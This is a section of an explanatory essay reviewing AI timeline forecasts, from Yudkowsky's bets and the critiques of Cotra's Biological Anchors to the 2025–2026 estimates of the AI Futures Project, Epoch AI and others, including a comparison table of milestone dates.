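Yudkowsky has made few forecasts with dates. In 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic year for AI that improves itself beyond human control, which he later treated as a mistake. Commenters in the 2025 discussion brought up two later statements. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he guessed that scaling up ChatGPT wouldn't be enough for human-level AI, and that human-level AI would take surprisingly long to arrive. He added that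 children conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which a commenter took to imply a median of late 2028. Yudkowsky replied that his real position had been "I don't know", and that he named a direction only because people insisted on one.

Read generously, his bet expressed a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, compared with Cotra's 10 per cent. If transformative AI arrives by then, he will beat Cotra by 2.3 bits on the usual logarithmic score. If it doesn't, Cotra will beat him by 0.85 bits. *Biological Anchors* notes that he didn't offer the odds entirely seriously, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much is still undecided.

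Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, didn't think the comparison with earlier forecasts undermined the report much. Later compute models fit the law badly. Davidson's date was about 20 years away in 2023, and GATE, a later Epoch AI model of automation and the economy, gives 2034 with its median settings.

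The blogger nostalgebraist's criticism has held up best, though partly by accident. He mainly objected that Cotra's elaborate model depended on Moore's law continuing. The model's estimated chance of transformative AI this century was 78 per cent with Cotra's hardware forecast, but 34 per cent if computing stopped getting cheaper. A defender replied that this was unsurprising, because Cotra had spread the compute required over about 20 orders of magnitude, so changing the compute available by seven orders was bound to make a large difference.

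Hardware turned out not to be the problem, but nostalgebraist had also noted briefly that the software forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers and deserved even less trust. Alexander credits him with seeing that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, went further and predicted that software would improve faster than Cotra expected.

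Forecasts can also be too early. One commenter in the 2025 discussion noted that Anthropic officially expected something like a "country of geniuses" in a data centre by early 2027, and that other prominent forecasts were also for 2027. The commenter argued that Cotra will deserve some credit for resisting those dates if they prove much too early.

### What forecasters use now

Leading forecasters have mostly stopped estimating the compute requirement from the brain, but many still use effective compute. The AI Futures Project combines it with time horizons because extending the horizons by calendar date alone can't account for a shortage of chips or researchers, or for AI speeding up its own development.

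The dates have still moved a lot. The model behind AI 2027 predicted superhuman coders in 2027 or 2028. The AI Futures Project published a replacement eight months later that gave 2032, mostly because the project had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research, and less because of new evidence. Three months after that, the project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had become earlier by a similar amount. The project defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

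| Forecast | What sets the date | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Effective compute, time horizons and judgement | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| AI revenue trend | Revenue alone | Revenue of $100 trillion a year | end of 2031 |
| Kwa, 2026 | Effective compute and the share of research AI automates | 99 per cent of AI research automated | about 2032 |
| GATE | Effective compute and a biological anchor | Human-level AI | 2034 |

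Extrapolating AI revenue doesn't require a measure of compute. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing 4.1× a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, in six years. The AI Futures Project gives this extrapolation some weight, but points out that every earlier technology sector that grew so fast eventually levelled off.

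Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects inputs (compute, investment, data and energy) separately from benchmark results in software, mathematics, biology and weather forecasting. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind its capabilities index.

These dates are closer together than Cotra's anchors were, but they refer to different milestones, and a single median does not show how unsure each forecaster is. In December 2025 Lifland's median was mid-2032, with a 10 per cent chance of arrival before mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance of arrival after 2085. He had set his median a year and a half later than the model's, mainly because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes and left out possible data shortages.
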